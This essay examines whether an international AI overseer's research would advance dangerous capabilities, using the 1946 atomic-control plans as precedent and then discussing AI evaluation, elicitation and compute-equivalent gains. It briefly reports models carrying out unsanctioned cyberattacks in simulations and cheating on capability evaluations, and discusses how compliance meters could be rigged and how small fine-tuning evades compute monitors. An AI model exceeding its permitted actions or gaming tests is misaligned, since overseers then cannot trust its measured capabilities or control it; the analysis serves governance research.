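# The risk that an international overseer's own research advances dangerous AI capabilities

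## Why a control body would do research on the technology it controls

An international overseer of artificial intelligence (AI) would be a body that sets or enforces limits on what states and companies may develop. Its founders would have to decide what research its charter allows or requires. A broad research mandate would help inspectors keep up with the technology, which they must do to recognize what in it is dangerous. But research on a dangerous technology usually advances it, so an overseer that studies the most powerful AI systems might add to the danger it exists to contain. The size of this risk depends on what the research involves, who learns the results and how well the body keeps its secrets.

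Scientists and diplomats faced the same problem with atomic energy, and the plan the United States proposed in 1946 is the main precedent.

### The Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to work out what safeguards the country should seek in the coming United Nations talks on atomic energy. The committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, but it left most of the thinking to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Chester Barnard of the New Jersey Bell telephone company, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos,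 and in March they submitted a unanimous text, now usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Oppenheimer was the report's main author, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all the uranium and thorium worth mining, and run the refineries, separation plants and large reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would keep the activities the group considered safe, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors and certain power stations, under licence from the Authority and with light inspection.

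### Why the inspectors had to be researchers

The consultants began with inspection, as most people did at the time. Nations would run their own atomic industries, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors to check. The consultants unanimously rejected this plan, partly because most of the steps toward producing atomic power are also steps toward making a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator intended. Inspection would also take too many people (one estimate put 300 inspectors in a single plant for separating uranium), and checking other people's honesty would give able scientists "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

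The controlling agency also needed to do research in order to detect cheating. Nobody can search sensibly for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard", and an operator bent on cheating would hide the discoveries that made it possible. The agency therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade its controls. If it did only police work, it would soon fall behind.

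Barnard and colleagues changed what counted as a violation so that inspectors would not have to judge intent. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a danger signal, whatever its owner says it is for. This works only if somebody can list the forbidden activities. The group called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution to one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium 235 of sufficient quality and quantity, and making a weapon from that. All other activities could stay under national control.

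The list would go out of date, however. The consultants wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". The best example is denaturing, which means mixing something into plutonium or uranium 235 so that it still fuels a reactor but does not readily explode. They were willing to leave some denatured material with nations, since no method then known would make an effective bomb from it unless somebody first took the denaturant out. They conceded that a better bomb design might change this, though they thought it doubtful and certain to require a very major scientific effort. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of power, and this would probably remain true of such plants, but no law of nature guaranteed it. Some material other than uranium or thorium might also turn out to be usable one day.

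The consultants reasoned that whoever knew most about the field would be the one to notice when the line between safe and dangerous activities moved, so the Authority had to remain the "best informed agency." That meant studying atomic explosives itself. Whether denatured plutonium can be made to explode, for example, is a question about bomb design, and people who have never worked on bomb design are poorly placed to answer it. The consultants allowed that such research might also yield something useful for peaceful purposes, but that was not their reason for proposing it.

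The consultants had two supporting arguments. The first was that a general ban on studying such weapons would be hard to enforce, and dangerous even if it held, because ignorance about them is itself a source of danger. The second was that scientists who would never join a police force might well join a laboratory. These scientists could also visit national reactors in "the dual role of research workers and inspectors", offering engineering advice and seeing more than any auditor would.

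It seems hard to dispute that inspectors need current technical knowledge, but the argument that they must also develop the technology is weaker. When the consultants explained why hands-on development work was necessary, their examples were designing reactors and prospecting for ore, neither of which is weapons work. They justified explosives research by the possibility of surprise. Yet elsewhere in the same text they argued that surprises of the relevant sort were unlikely. Uranium was indispensable, they wrote, and there was no evidence that this would soon change, so a system of control could rest on that fact for a decade or two. The two positions are compatible, since the basic physics can be settled while bomb design is still at an early stage. But on the consultants' own account, the explosives research was largely a precaution, and it would make the control body steadily better at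 designing atomic bombs. Acheson's committee seems to have recognized this problem. Its covering letter put the construction of the bomb last among the secrets the United States would hand over, to follow only when the Authority was ready to take on research in explosives.

### Baruch's exclusive right

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice as US delegate, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The fourth of the fourteen measures in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gave the Authority the "sole and exclusive right to conduct research in the field of atomic explosives". Lilienthal's consultants had already put explosives research under the Authority's exclusive jurisdiction, and Baruch repeated almost word for word their reasoning that the Authority had to be the best-informed agency. On the research monopoly he mostly restated their recommendation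 as a right, so the usual contrast between a trusting report and a stern Baruch can mislead here.

The consultants wanted knowledge so that the Authority could see danger coming. Baruch wanted that too, but he also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, to back up its legal powers with "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". On this view the body's superiority is part of how it enforces the rules, which makes it much harder to say when it has done enough research. A body that needs only to recognise a new kind of bomb could stop once it understood the principle, but one that has to stay ahead of every possible rival has no natural stopping point.

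An "exclusive" right to do this research bars everyone else from the work, which is the purpose of a control treaty. It also means that any lawful progress in bomb design happens in one place. Baruch proposed that once adequate controls were working, the manufacture of bombs should stop, existing bombs should be disposed of, and the Authority should receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. The Authority's laboratory would then lead the field, and every advance would come from it. The same would hold for AI under a halt, an agreement that nobody outside the overseer may develop systems beyond a set level.

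The 1946 proposal made a carefully reasoned case for an overseer with a weapons laboratory, but the arrangement was never tried. Baruch insisted that no great power should be able to veto punishment for violations, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December 1946, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was given the narrower job of regulation and oversight.

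### What changes when the technology is AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly run the model on enormous amounts of text, code or images, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the weights slightly. After this long and expensive main run, developers train the model further to follow instructions, use software tools or improve at a particular skill. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, for instance to remove the original developer's safeguards. Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

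A capability is anything a model can do, whether or not its makers wanted it, and an evaluation is a test for one. In September 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time and the knowledge of how to build them, and it moves fast. The institute found that recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, perform about as well on tests of cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

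This makes the 1946 argument for research stronger in one respect. Lilienthal's consultants hoped for rules that would stay valid for ten or twenty years, but an AI overseer could not count on its rules lasting ten or twenty months. It also could not rely on ready-made tests. In July 2026 the UK institute's testers reported that they had found models cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations, so an inspector who simply recorded the scores would have misjudged what the models could do. In November the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Someone has to do the research on tests and safety techniques before anyone can sensibly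 enforce a limit.

AI also makes the argument much more dangerous to act on in another respect. A bomb needs fissile material, and without a source of uranium "no amount of knowledge" could produce one, as the historian Alex Wellerstein puts it in a passage that Summerscales quotes. The consultants could therefore be fairly relaxed about loose talk. They reckoned that all the theory passed on by word of mouth or written note might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time, and would still leave it with a programme of many years. A trained AI model, however, is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and the copy is the finished product. The recipient still needs computer chips to run it, and a great many to run it at scale, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it, so physical scarcity limits those who take a model much less than those who build one.

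### The nearest existing bodies

No international overseer of AI exists. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling on nations to agree on common guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his hope for a compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Governments have only a handful of research bodies, which lack the power to stop anyone.

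The work of the UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the country's technology ministry, best shows what an overseer's research might look like. Its agenda of May 2025, as techUK (2025) summarises it, covers the most pressing risks, better methods of evaluation, and alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and containing them when they do not. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and influence on human opinions among the risks. The institute also pays for research elsewhere, and by February 2026 it had welcomed the first 60 projects under an alignment fund totalling £27 million. The government promised the institute another £120 million in October. Yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no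 legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on the companies' goodwill for access to the most advanced models, and they describe that access as under threat. An overseer could avoid this problem with a treaty right of access or by having its own models.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to test models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with institutes of this type. Such institutes compare their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members published an account in February 2026 of where they agreed about evaluations and which questions remained open.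 The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to assess and summarise existing research, not to run its own experiments.

These mandates are modest compared with that of the Atomic Development Authority. But even measuring a dangerous capability well means learning a good deal about how to bring it out, and a body with real powers would be pressed to go further. If it followed the reasoning of 1946, its staff would know more about the most powerful AI than anyone outside, and this could go wrong in three ways.

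The overseer could become a developer if its researchers made AI systems more capable as a by-product of testing them or making them safer, or if its charter told them to train frontier models, as proposals for an international AI laboratory would. It could also leak model weights, methods or other secrets. Wartime Los Alamos was a secret military laboratory, yet Summerscales notes that the Soviet Union was building its own bomb with information from spies there while governments were setting up the UN talks. An overseer with staff from many countries and duties to all of them would find it harder to keep secrets.

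The last possibility is that the overseer spreads dangerous knowledge with full authorisation, through the papers it publishes, the inspectors it trains and the findings it owes to its member states. Lilienthal's consultants would not have seen this as a failure. They wrote that once their plan was in full operation there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy", and they regarded that as the firmest basis of security. They could accept this openness because the Authority would still own the uranium. An AI overseer that shared as freely would have no comparable material to control once a model's weights had been leaked or published.

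## What the 1946 authority's research on atomic explosives would have involved

Baruch asked that the authority have the exclusive right to research atomic explosives and explained why, but he did not say what the research would involve. Oppenheimer (1947) described much of it in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*. The text is a slightly condensed version of his testimony to the control committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 29 April 1947. Delegates had already drafted working papers on how an international agency might operate, and he was there to comment on the research it would do.

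### Which questions about bombs are peaceful

Oppenheimer sorted research on bombs by the purpose it could serve. Designing a bomb's fuses or delivery instruments, or finding small savings in its material, made little sense to him except as preparation for war. But even in a peaceful world, an agency might need to learn which materials can explode, which "principles of assembly" work and what happens in an atomic explosion. Assembly means bringing a bomb's nuclear material together fast enough for the chain reaction to run before the material flies apart. Physicists did not yet fully understand the limits of these weapons, and he could not feel confident in a security system if it left questions unanswered that they could settle by experiment.

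He did not state the test behind this division, but it seems to be whether an answer could change the rules. If denatured plutonium can explode, the agency has to stop leaving it with nations, whereas a better fuse would not affect inspections. Some research is harder to classify, because a design that halves the plutonium in a bomb also halves the amount whose disappearance should alarm an inspector. Research on efficiency can therefore bear on control as well. And nobody can find out what happens in an atomic explosion without learning a good deal about how to make a better bomb.

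His one other argument for the work was that atomic blasts might someday be useful for excavation or for controlling the weather. He was not very hopeful about this and asked only that the founders not rule it out.

Some of the research he wanted would have helped inspectors and almost nobody else. He wanted the agency to be free to study whether radioactivity could reveal a secret plant, as some people had suggested. He also wanted it to look for a simple, reliable way to detect a bomb set off in a remote area. A cheat might have learned from these studies what to hide, but not how to build anything.

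### Three monopolies and a few laboratories

Oppenheimer counted an understanding of explosives among the agency's primary duties, along with developing reactors, producing nuclear fuel and finding raw materials. The agency had to do this work in laboratories of its own, but a primary duty did not by itself exclude anybody else. He thought a monopoly appropriate in only three fields:

- atomic explosives, because national agencies could use such studies only for war;
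- the part of reactor development that uses large amounts of explosive or potentially explosive material, because a nation that diverted so much of it would be a military menace;
- the use of fission products, the radioactive debris that reactors leave behind, as poisons. He offered this one as a possibility and did not insist on it.

He disagreed with the American working paper on the first of these. He saw little point in forbidding people to think about atomic explosives, because the ban would be hard to enforce. He would have prohibited only activities that require significant quantities of nuclear fuel, because a competent agency would know where the fuel was. Military staffs would keep thinking about targets and bombers, and he would only have implored them to stop. Under his plan, the agency's monopoly therefore covered experiments but not theory. Any national group could take an idea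 from the agency's laboratory and develop it on paper, although only the agency could lawfully test it.

He guessed that once the authority was flourishing, its work might occupy ten per cent of the world's physicists and chemists, and perhaps five per cent each of the chemical and mining engineers. They would work in about half a dozen large laboratories with planned programmes, modelled on wartime laboratories. Very little of this work would concern explosives. He thought that one or two laboratories "poking around" in the fundamentals would probably be enough, and that public discussion had given the subject far too much prominence. He could imagine a decade in which the authority had no ideas worth trying and no interest in making bombs five per cent more efficient.

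This is a much smaller undertaking than Baruch's wish for leadership in atomic knowledge suggests, and it would have advanced bomb-making less. But it might not have stayed small, because good physicists do not remain in an idle laboratory for ten years, and Lilienthal's consultants had counted on research to attract good people.

Oppenheimer also told the committee that scientists and engineers look down on each other, so a laboratory that mixes inquiry with development soon does only one or the other. He recalled that Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first reactor, was somewhat horrified when he arrived at Los Alamos to find that "the people here are actually interested in developing atomic weapons." Oppenheimer told the story to explain why the agency should keep pure science in separate laboratories. But he had included explosives among the tasks of the large development laboratories,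 and the story is a reason to doubt that their staff would have stopped at fundamental research.

### How quickly the safe list came into question

Within two weeks of publication, scientists had to qualify what the consultants had said about denaturing, which was part of their line between safe and dangerous activities. The State Department released the text on 28 March 1946, and readers particularly noticed the denaturing claim. General Groves called together leading scientists of the bomb project, and on 9 April the State Department (1946) issued their statement in a press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Its twelve signers included Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had both helped to write the original proposal.

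The signatories explained that a denaturant is an isotope of the same element as the explosive and has the same chemical properties, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Removing the denaturant takes a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years.

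That margin holds only if the plant does not already exist. The scientists wrote that without reasonable assurance of this, it would be unwise to count on denaturing for a delay of even a year. They added that some denatured materials would still make a weapon, though a much less effective one. They thought denaturing would help within the wider plan, but that no system of control could rest on it alone.

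Two months later Baruch told the Commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, and he asked for constant re-examination of the dividing line. In April 1947 Oppenheimer told the control committee that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any of his American colleagues could say how useful denaturants would be. He could say only that they would be of some use but could not be a complete scheme of control.

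In the press release, the scientists were correcting readers' interpretation of a text that had left out the technical facts for secrecy. Nobody had discovered anything new in the previous twelve days, and the scientists maintained that the consultants had never claimed more than the release did. The episode still supports the case for research, because a year of expert discussion had not settled a question on which part of the safe list depended. To settle it, somebody would have to try to make denatured material explode, which Oppenheimer gave as an example of the explosives laboratories' work.

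If the laboratory had succeeded, however, it would have invented a way to make bombs from material that the agency had already distributed to nations. The agency would have needed to recall that material before outsiders learned the result, but Oppenheimer wanted complete openness even about explosives. A discovery that justified tighter rules could therefore have helped some of the states under those rules build bombs.

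### Handing over the secrets in stages

In 1946 nearly everything the agency would need to know about bombs was an American secret. The United States would have to share it with an international staff, and the planners asked how much time this would save a rival. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (formally the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946), theory alone would help a rival to discard unworkable designs, settle design features that depend on theoretical knowledge and work on several steps at once. The consultants guessed that this would save a year or so at most. Acheson's committee was slightly more definite in the letter at the front of the report, writing that if a nation had the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself within five years, the earliest disclosures might shorten that by as much as a year.

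The consultants proposed releasing information in stages. Delegates negotiating the treaty would get a limited set of facts, mostly about constructive uses, containing "almost nothing of know-how". More would follow once a charter existed and the Authority was ready to begin work. Other categories, including whatever weapons research would need, "may be reserved" for later still. That wording left the timing to negotiators, but Acheson's committee put information about the construction of the bomb last.

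The consultants compared their first stage with a classification that a committee of seven scientists had drawn up for the bomb project in December 1945. The committee had sorted the project's secrets into those to publish at once, those to publish eventually and those to keep secret unless effective international control existed. Everything the delegates needed for the opening talks was already public or belonged to the first two groups. The last group contained the details of how to make weapons and design production plants.

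The Authority's explosives laboratory would have needed the practical skill of bomb-making, which the consultants considered a great part of the American advantage. They wrote that when the Authority took up work in any field, it must receive all the information bearing on that field, "practical as well as theoretical". The skill would therefore have passed to a staff drawn from many countries when the laboratory opened. The "year or so" estimate covered only theory. The consultants accepted the later loss of the practical advantage because they expected physical control to have replaced secrecy by then. The Authority's first job would be to gain control of raw materials, and the charter could require it to certify that it had done so before going further.

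Releasing weapons knowledge last was a sensible precaution against rivals, but it was in tension with the purpose of the research. The consultants wanted the Authority to permit small laboratory reactors with denatured fuel "even in the earliest days". If explosives research had started late, the Authority would have handed out denatured material before its own staff could test whether it was safe. The risk was tolerable because the quantities were small, but it shows that the early system would have depended on knowing where the uranium was, and very little on a weapons laboratory.

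### The seized plant

Baruch was concerned that a nation could instead gain time by seizing one of the Authority's production plants. In *The Baruch Plan* he told the Commission that another country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb. Once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a nation that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared secretly.

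Both conditions in that estimate come from the plan. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no nation had them all, and it would spread knowledge because international control was impossible without it. The consultants had also considered seizure and saw it mainly as an alarm, since a nation that took over a plant would reveal its intentions and give others time to respond. Baruch's figure suggests how long they might have.

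He said the warning time would depend on many factors, including the plants' safety features and how far the Authority had eliminated illegal preparation. He did not mention the Authority's own weapons research, which bears directly on the estimate. Whoever seizes a plant still needs a bomb design that works with the material inside, and people who know how to build it. A government whose scientists had spent a few years in the international explosives laboratory would have lawfully acquired both, so in its case the 12 months would look like an upper estimate.

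### What the Commission recommended and how the Soviet side answered

The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the research monopoly almost unchanged. In its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the majority recommended that the agency stay at the forefront of atomic knowledge and that it alone have the right to carry on "atomic research for destructive purposes". National research in nuclear physics that bore directly on atomic energy would come under safeguards. Scientists would remain free to pursue and publish pure science, provided it involved no dangerous use or purpose.

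The Commission's scientific committee had worked entirely from published information. It conceded that somebody might already have made a major discovery in secret, or might do so within a few years, and that this could significantly affect the problem of control. An agency that did its own research would be less likely to be surprised by such a discovery than a committee limited to published work.

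The Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft. The journalist Peter Kihss (1946) reported in *1946: Creating the Postwar World* that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the other ten members voted in favour.

During 1947 the majority filled in the details, while Professor Skobeltzyn, the Soviet scientist assigned to the talks, stayed out of the working groups. By late August seven governments, including the American, British, French and Chinese, had endorsed six detailed papers. The press dispatch *Seven States Agree on Plan* describes an agency with sole control of all dangerous atomic activities and the final decision on which military research to outlaw. In September the Commission adopted these proposals as its second report. The Soviet Union now voted against and Poland abstained (*United Nations Atomic Energy News*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1947).

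The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) indicates that the second report kept the prohibition. Its entry under atomic weapons lists research and development "prohibited to nations and persons". The power described in the press account went further than this prohibition. An agency that decides which research is too dangerous for others, and then has the sole right to do it, sets the extent of its own monopoly. Any research it added to the forbidden list would be reserved for its own laboratory, and nobody outside could check by experiment whether that research belonged on the list.

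The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned before international control began. Its draft convention of June 1946 would have bound states never to use atomic weapons, to prohibit their production and storage, and to destroy all stocks within three months of the convention's entry into force. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, defended this order before the Security Council on 16 June 1948, in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that the only purpose of control was to make sure that states kept the ban. He called the American plan a sort of "international trust" under United States control, which American financial and industrial monopolies would run as they thought fit. The Soviet side did accept some control, and proposed periodic inspection of mines and production plants, accounting for atomic materials, and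 special investigations of suspected breaches.

Weapons research seems to have been one of the points in dispute with the Soviet Union. The Commission's index places research for destructive purposes on one of the two pages where the second report lists those disagreements. Gromyko's general argument suggests why. In Moscow's view, if an agency dominated by Washington ran the world's only lawful weapons laboratory, the American monopoly would continue under an international name. And if treaties forbade producing and storing atomic weapons, a laboratory whose research required test explosions would be hard to justify.

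These arguments should not be given too much weight, however. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an online collection of Soviet documents, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Changing the research clause would probably not have won them over.

The Commission admitted the stalemate in its third report, in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had exploded its own nuclear device, as Leneice Wu recounts in her 1972 history for the US Congress, also called *The Baruch Plan*.

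### What the agency might have learned about fusion

The laboratory was never set up, so only a thought experiment can show where its research would have led. The hydrogen bomb is the obvious case to consider.

All the planning of 1946 concerned fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion, which powers the sun, joins light atoms such as hydrogen. Oppenheimer told the committee that every month or so somebody brought him a scheme for doing this on earth, and that all the schemes he had heard were unsound. But no law of nature ruled it out, so he wanted the agency to be able to explore any scheme that nobody could prove unsound on paper. Four years later, at Los Alamos, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, in which a fission bomb compresses and heats a separate charge of fusion fuel.

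An agency with a duty to be the best informed could hardly have ignored the question of whether light atoms could be set off without uranium. The whole system depended on controlling uranium and thorium, and in April 1946 the signatories of the denaturing statement had written that there was no foreseeable way to release atomic energy without uranium. If somebody found a way, a monopoly of uranium would no longer protect anyone.

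We can only guess whether the authority would have found a workable hydrogen bomb design by 1951. With one or two laboratories exploring the problem and no threat from a rival, it might well have taken longer than Los Alamos did, or never have tried. On the other hand, it could have drawn on a large share of the world's physicists, with no secrecy between them, and Oppenheimer argued that such openness speeds up development. If the governing board had taken Baruch's aim of leadership seriously, it would have funded a determined search.

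A mandate based on Oppenheimer's distinction between peaceful and warlike research would have allowed the agency to invent the hydrogen bomb. The design that Teller and Ulam found is a new principle of assembly, which he thought a peaceful agency might need to study. The work that the mandate would have forbidden as warlike (fuses, delivery and gains of a few per cent) would have added far less to the destructive power of atomic weapons. His distinction depends on the kind of question a researcher asks and takes no account of how dangerous the answer might be, which nobody knows in advance.

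Because the plan did not allow lasting secrets, scientists from every member state would have learned of the design. Members still could not have built a hydrogen bomb from the design alone, because it needs a fission bomb to set it off, and the agency would have held the uranium and plutonium. But a government that knew the design would have gained much more by seizing a plant. Baruch took some comfort from the thought that no nation would start a war with only one bomb. A hydrogen bomb can release hundreds of times the energy of the bombs dropped in 1945, so a government with one or two of them might be willing to start a war.

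If the authority had avoided this research, physicists in a national institute might still have found the same principle on paper, since Oppenheimer would not have banned theory. The authority would then not have known what to look for. But the physicists could not have tested the idea without fissile material, which the authority was supposed to be guarding.

The agency also would not have needed a finished design to protect its system of control. It needed to know whether fusion could make a bomb without fission. If calculations had shown that every promising scheme needed a fission bomb to start it, the agency could have concluded that guarding uranium was still enough, and stopped there. It might have missed some refinement, but it would not have had a blueprint to share with its members. It is doubtful that physicists who had come that close would have agreed to stop, and neither Oppenheimer's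 testimony nor the recommendations in the Commission's first report contained a rule requiring them to.

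## How testing and safety research can make AI models more capable

A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety. Spillovers can occur even when the research goes as planned, because a method that helps an inspector learn more about a model often makes the model more useful as well. For example, an inspector who finds a better way to question a model can use the same technique to get better work from it. This makes AI research harder to sort than the nuclear research of 1946, when physicists could tell which of their laboratories were working on bombs.

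An overseer's research would probably consist of developing ways to check that developers obey the rules, testing models for dangerous capabilities, building models with a dangerous trait in order to study it, and looking for ways to make AI do what people intend. These kinds of research differ greatly in how much they would help someone build a more powerful model.

### Checking that developers obey the rules

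If a treaty limits the compute used in a training run, the overseer has to confirm what developers report. Its researchers would start from information about data centres, such as which chips they hold and what those chips have been running. They would try to develop tamper-proof meters, or records that link a finished model to the run that produced it. A developer who obtained such a device would learn very little about making better models.

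Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared this work, which they call verification, with three other areas where rivals such as the United States and China might cooperate. These were shared protocols (written procedures for tasks such as reporting accidents), shared infrastructure such as computers and software, and evaluations. For each area they considered whether joint work would advance the frontier, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judged verification and protocols less challenging, because verification mostly confirms existing claims and protocols mostly record what all the parties already know. Shared infrastructure can serve almost any purpose, and evaluations can include techniques that improve a model.

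An overseer would employ people from rival states, so the comparison applies to it fairly well. But the ranking is the group's reasoned judgement and is not based on measurements. The group did not weigh the benefits of each area, and said explicitly that states need not avoid joint work on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification has weak points too. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties its developers did not know about. An inspector in a data centre may see what hardware it uses and how its security works. A state that helps design the meter could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest designing such devices in the open and paying people to find the flaws. These are mainly problems of secrecy and sabotage, and would rarely make anyone's AI more capable. But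 an overseer could not confine itself to this work, because checking a limit on compute does not show what the models under the limit can do.

### Bringing out what a model can do

To test a model for a dangerous capability, an overseer needs access to the model, a set of realistic tasks, and people skilled at elicitation. Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do by prompting it differently, giving it tools or training it further. Without it the test is misleading, because a model that fails at a task on its own may succeed with a web browser and clearer instructions. The test produces a method as well as a score, and anyone with a similar model can use that method.

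In the best-known example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the phrase is a valuable technique for evaluators, and it is now also part of the standing instructions of some commercial models.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain test score using a new technique, and a model without the technique would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, if the improved model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

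"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" examined fourteen published techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. One team taught a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools. On questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, it then beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute. The additional training took about 0.1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. This was typical, and the figure was nearly always below 1 per cent, apart from the work of cleaning data for one mathematical model. Some techniques, such as instructing a model to reason step by step, required no further training, although they made the model more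 expensive to run.

These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one, though they had more in the overall pattern. They ran no experiments of their own and had to compare models that differed in other ways. People who invent a technique also tend to report the tests where it does best. If extra compute barely helps on a test, almost any improvement on that test will look equivalent to an enormous increase in compute, and for one mathematical model the estimate was 1.2 million times the compute. Most importantly, many of the gains are narrow. A calculator helps a model with sums, while more training compute helps with nearly everything, so a gain of 5 on one test does not make a model as good as one trained with five times the compute.

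Government testers have since found gains of the same sort. They often wrap a model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and break a long job into steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared models on a standard set of software engineering tasks, using either a very basic scaffold or the best scaffold built by outsiders. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. A new model in the basic scaffold did not match the best result from the previous generation. The institute also sought such gains by offering a bounty, in November 2024, for new evaluations and agent scaffolds that would help it assess dangerous capabilities.

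### What a fivefold gain is worth

The compute-equivalent gain can be used to estimate how much time a spillover might save developers. If the compute used for the most advanced models grows fivefold every year, a technique with a gain of 5 saves developers a year of waiting for compute to grow, on the tasks where the technique works. In general, the time saved in years is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. At the same growth rate, a gain of 20 saves nearly two years and a gain of 2 saves about five months. If compute grew only threefold a year, a gain of 5 would save almost eighteen months.

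The real effect may be much smaller, because the calculation compares the technique with no technique at all. Developers have a commercial reason to look for these methods and far better access to their own models. If they already use a method that gives a factor of 4, an overseer's method that gives a factor of 5 improves on it by only a quarter, which saves about seven weeks at fivefold annual growth. If they already use the overseer's method, publishing it saves them no time. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that using several techniques on the same task brings diminishing returns, so multiplying the gains from the two methods would probably overstate their combined effect.

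The later evidence on scaffolds is consistent with this. The UK AI Security Institute reported signs that the advantage of the best scaffolds had been shrinking, but it could not say why. Scaffolds might matter less for newer models, the tasks might have become too easy, or scaffold builders might not have caught up with the latest models. If models now come with most of the skills that scaffolds used to supply, an outside tester's scaffold adds little to what the developer has.

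Under a halt, however, frontier compute would have stopped growing, so a technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute would give developers capabilities the treaty was meant to prevent, rather than ones they would have had a year later anyway. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. With the technique, a lawful model trained at that limit would perform, on some tasks, like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. Monitors who watch for large training runs would not notice, because the further training uses so little compute. Davidson and colleagues raise this as a general problem for rules based on training compute. An overseer that found such a technique would have good reason to lower the limit, but it would first have to keep the technique from everyone who already held a lawful model. The atomic agency proposed in 1946 would have been in the same position if its physicists had managed to explode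 denatured plutonium.

### How a test becomes a training target

The test itself can also help a developer, even if the overseer never reveals how it got its scores. A good test of hacking skill contains realistic tasks, a safe place to attempt them and a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded. A developer training a model to hack needs the same things. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that successful attempts become more likely. The developer can use an automatic test for this with hardly any changes.

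Much of the value comes from the program that marks the answers. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions to check them, and the researchers trained the model further on the correct ones. On one coding test, this improved the model as much as more than 22 times the training compute would have, for about 0.04 per cent of the training cost. In a related experiment, researchers trained a small model on a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5 to 21.5 per cent when they used the solutions unchecked, and to 38.2 per cent when they first removed the wrong ones.

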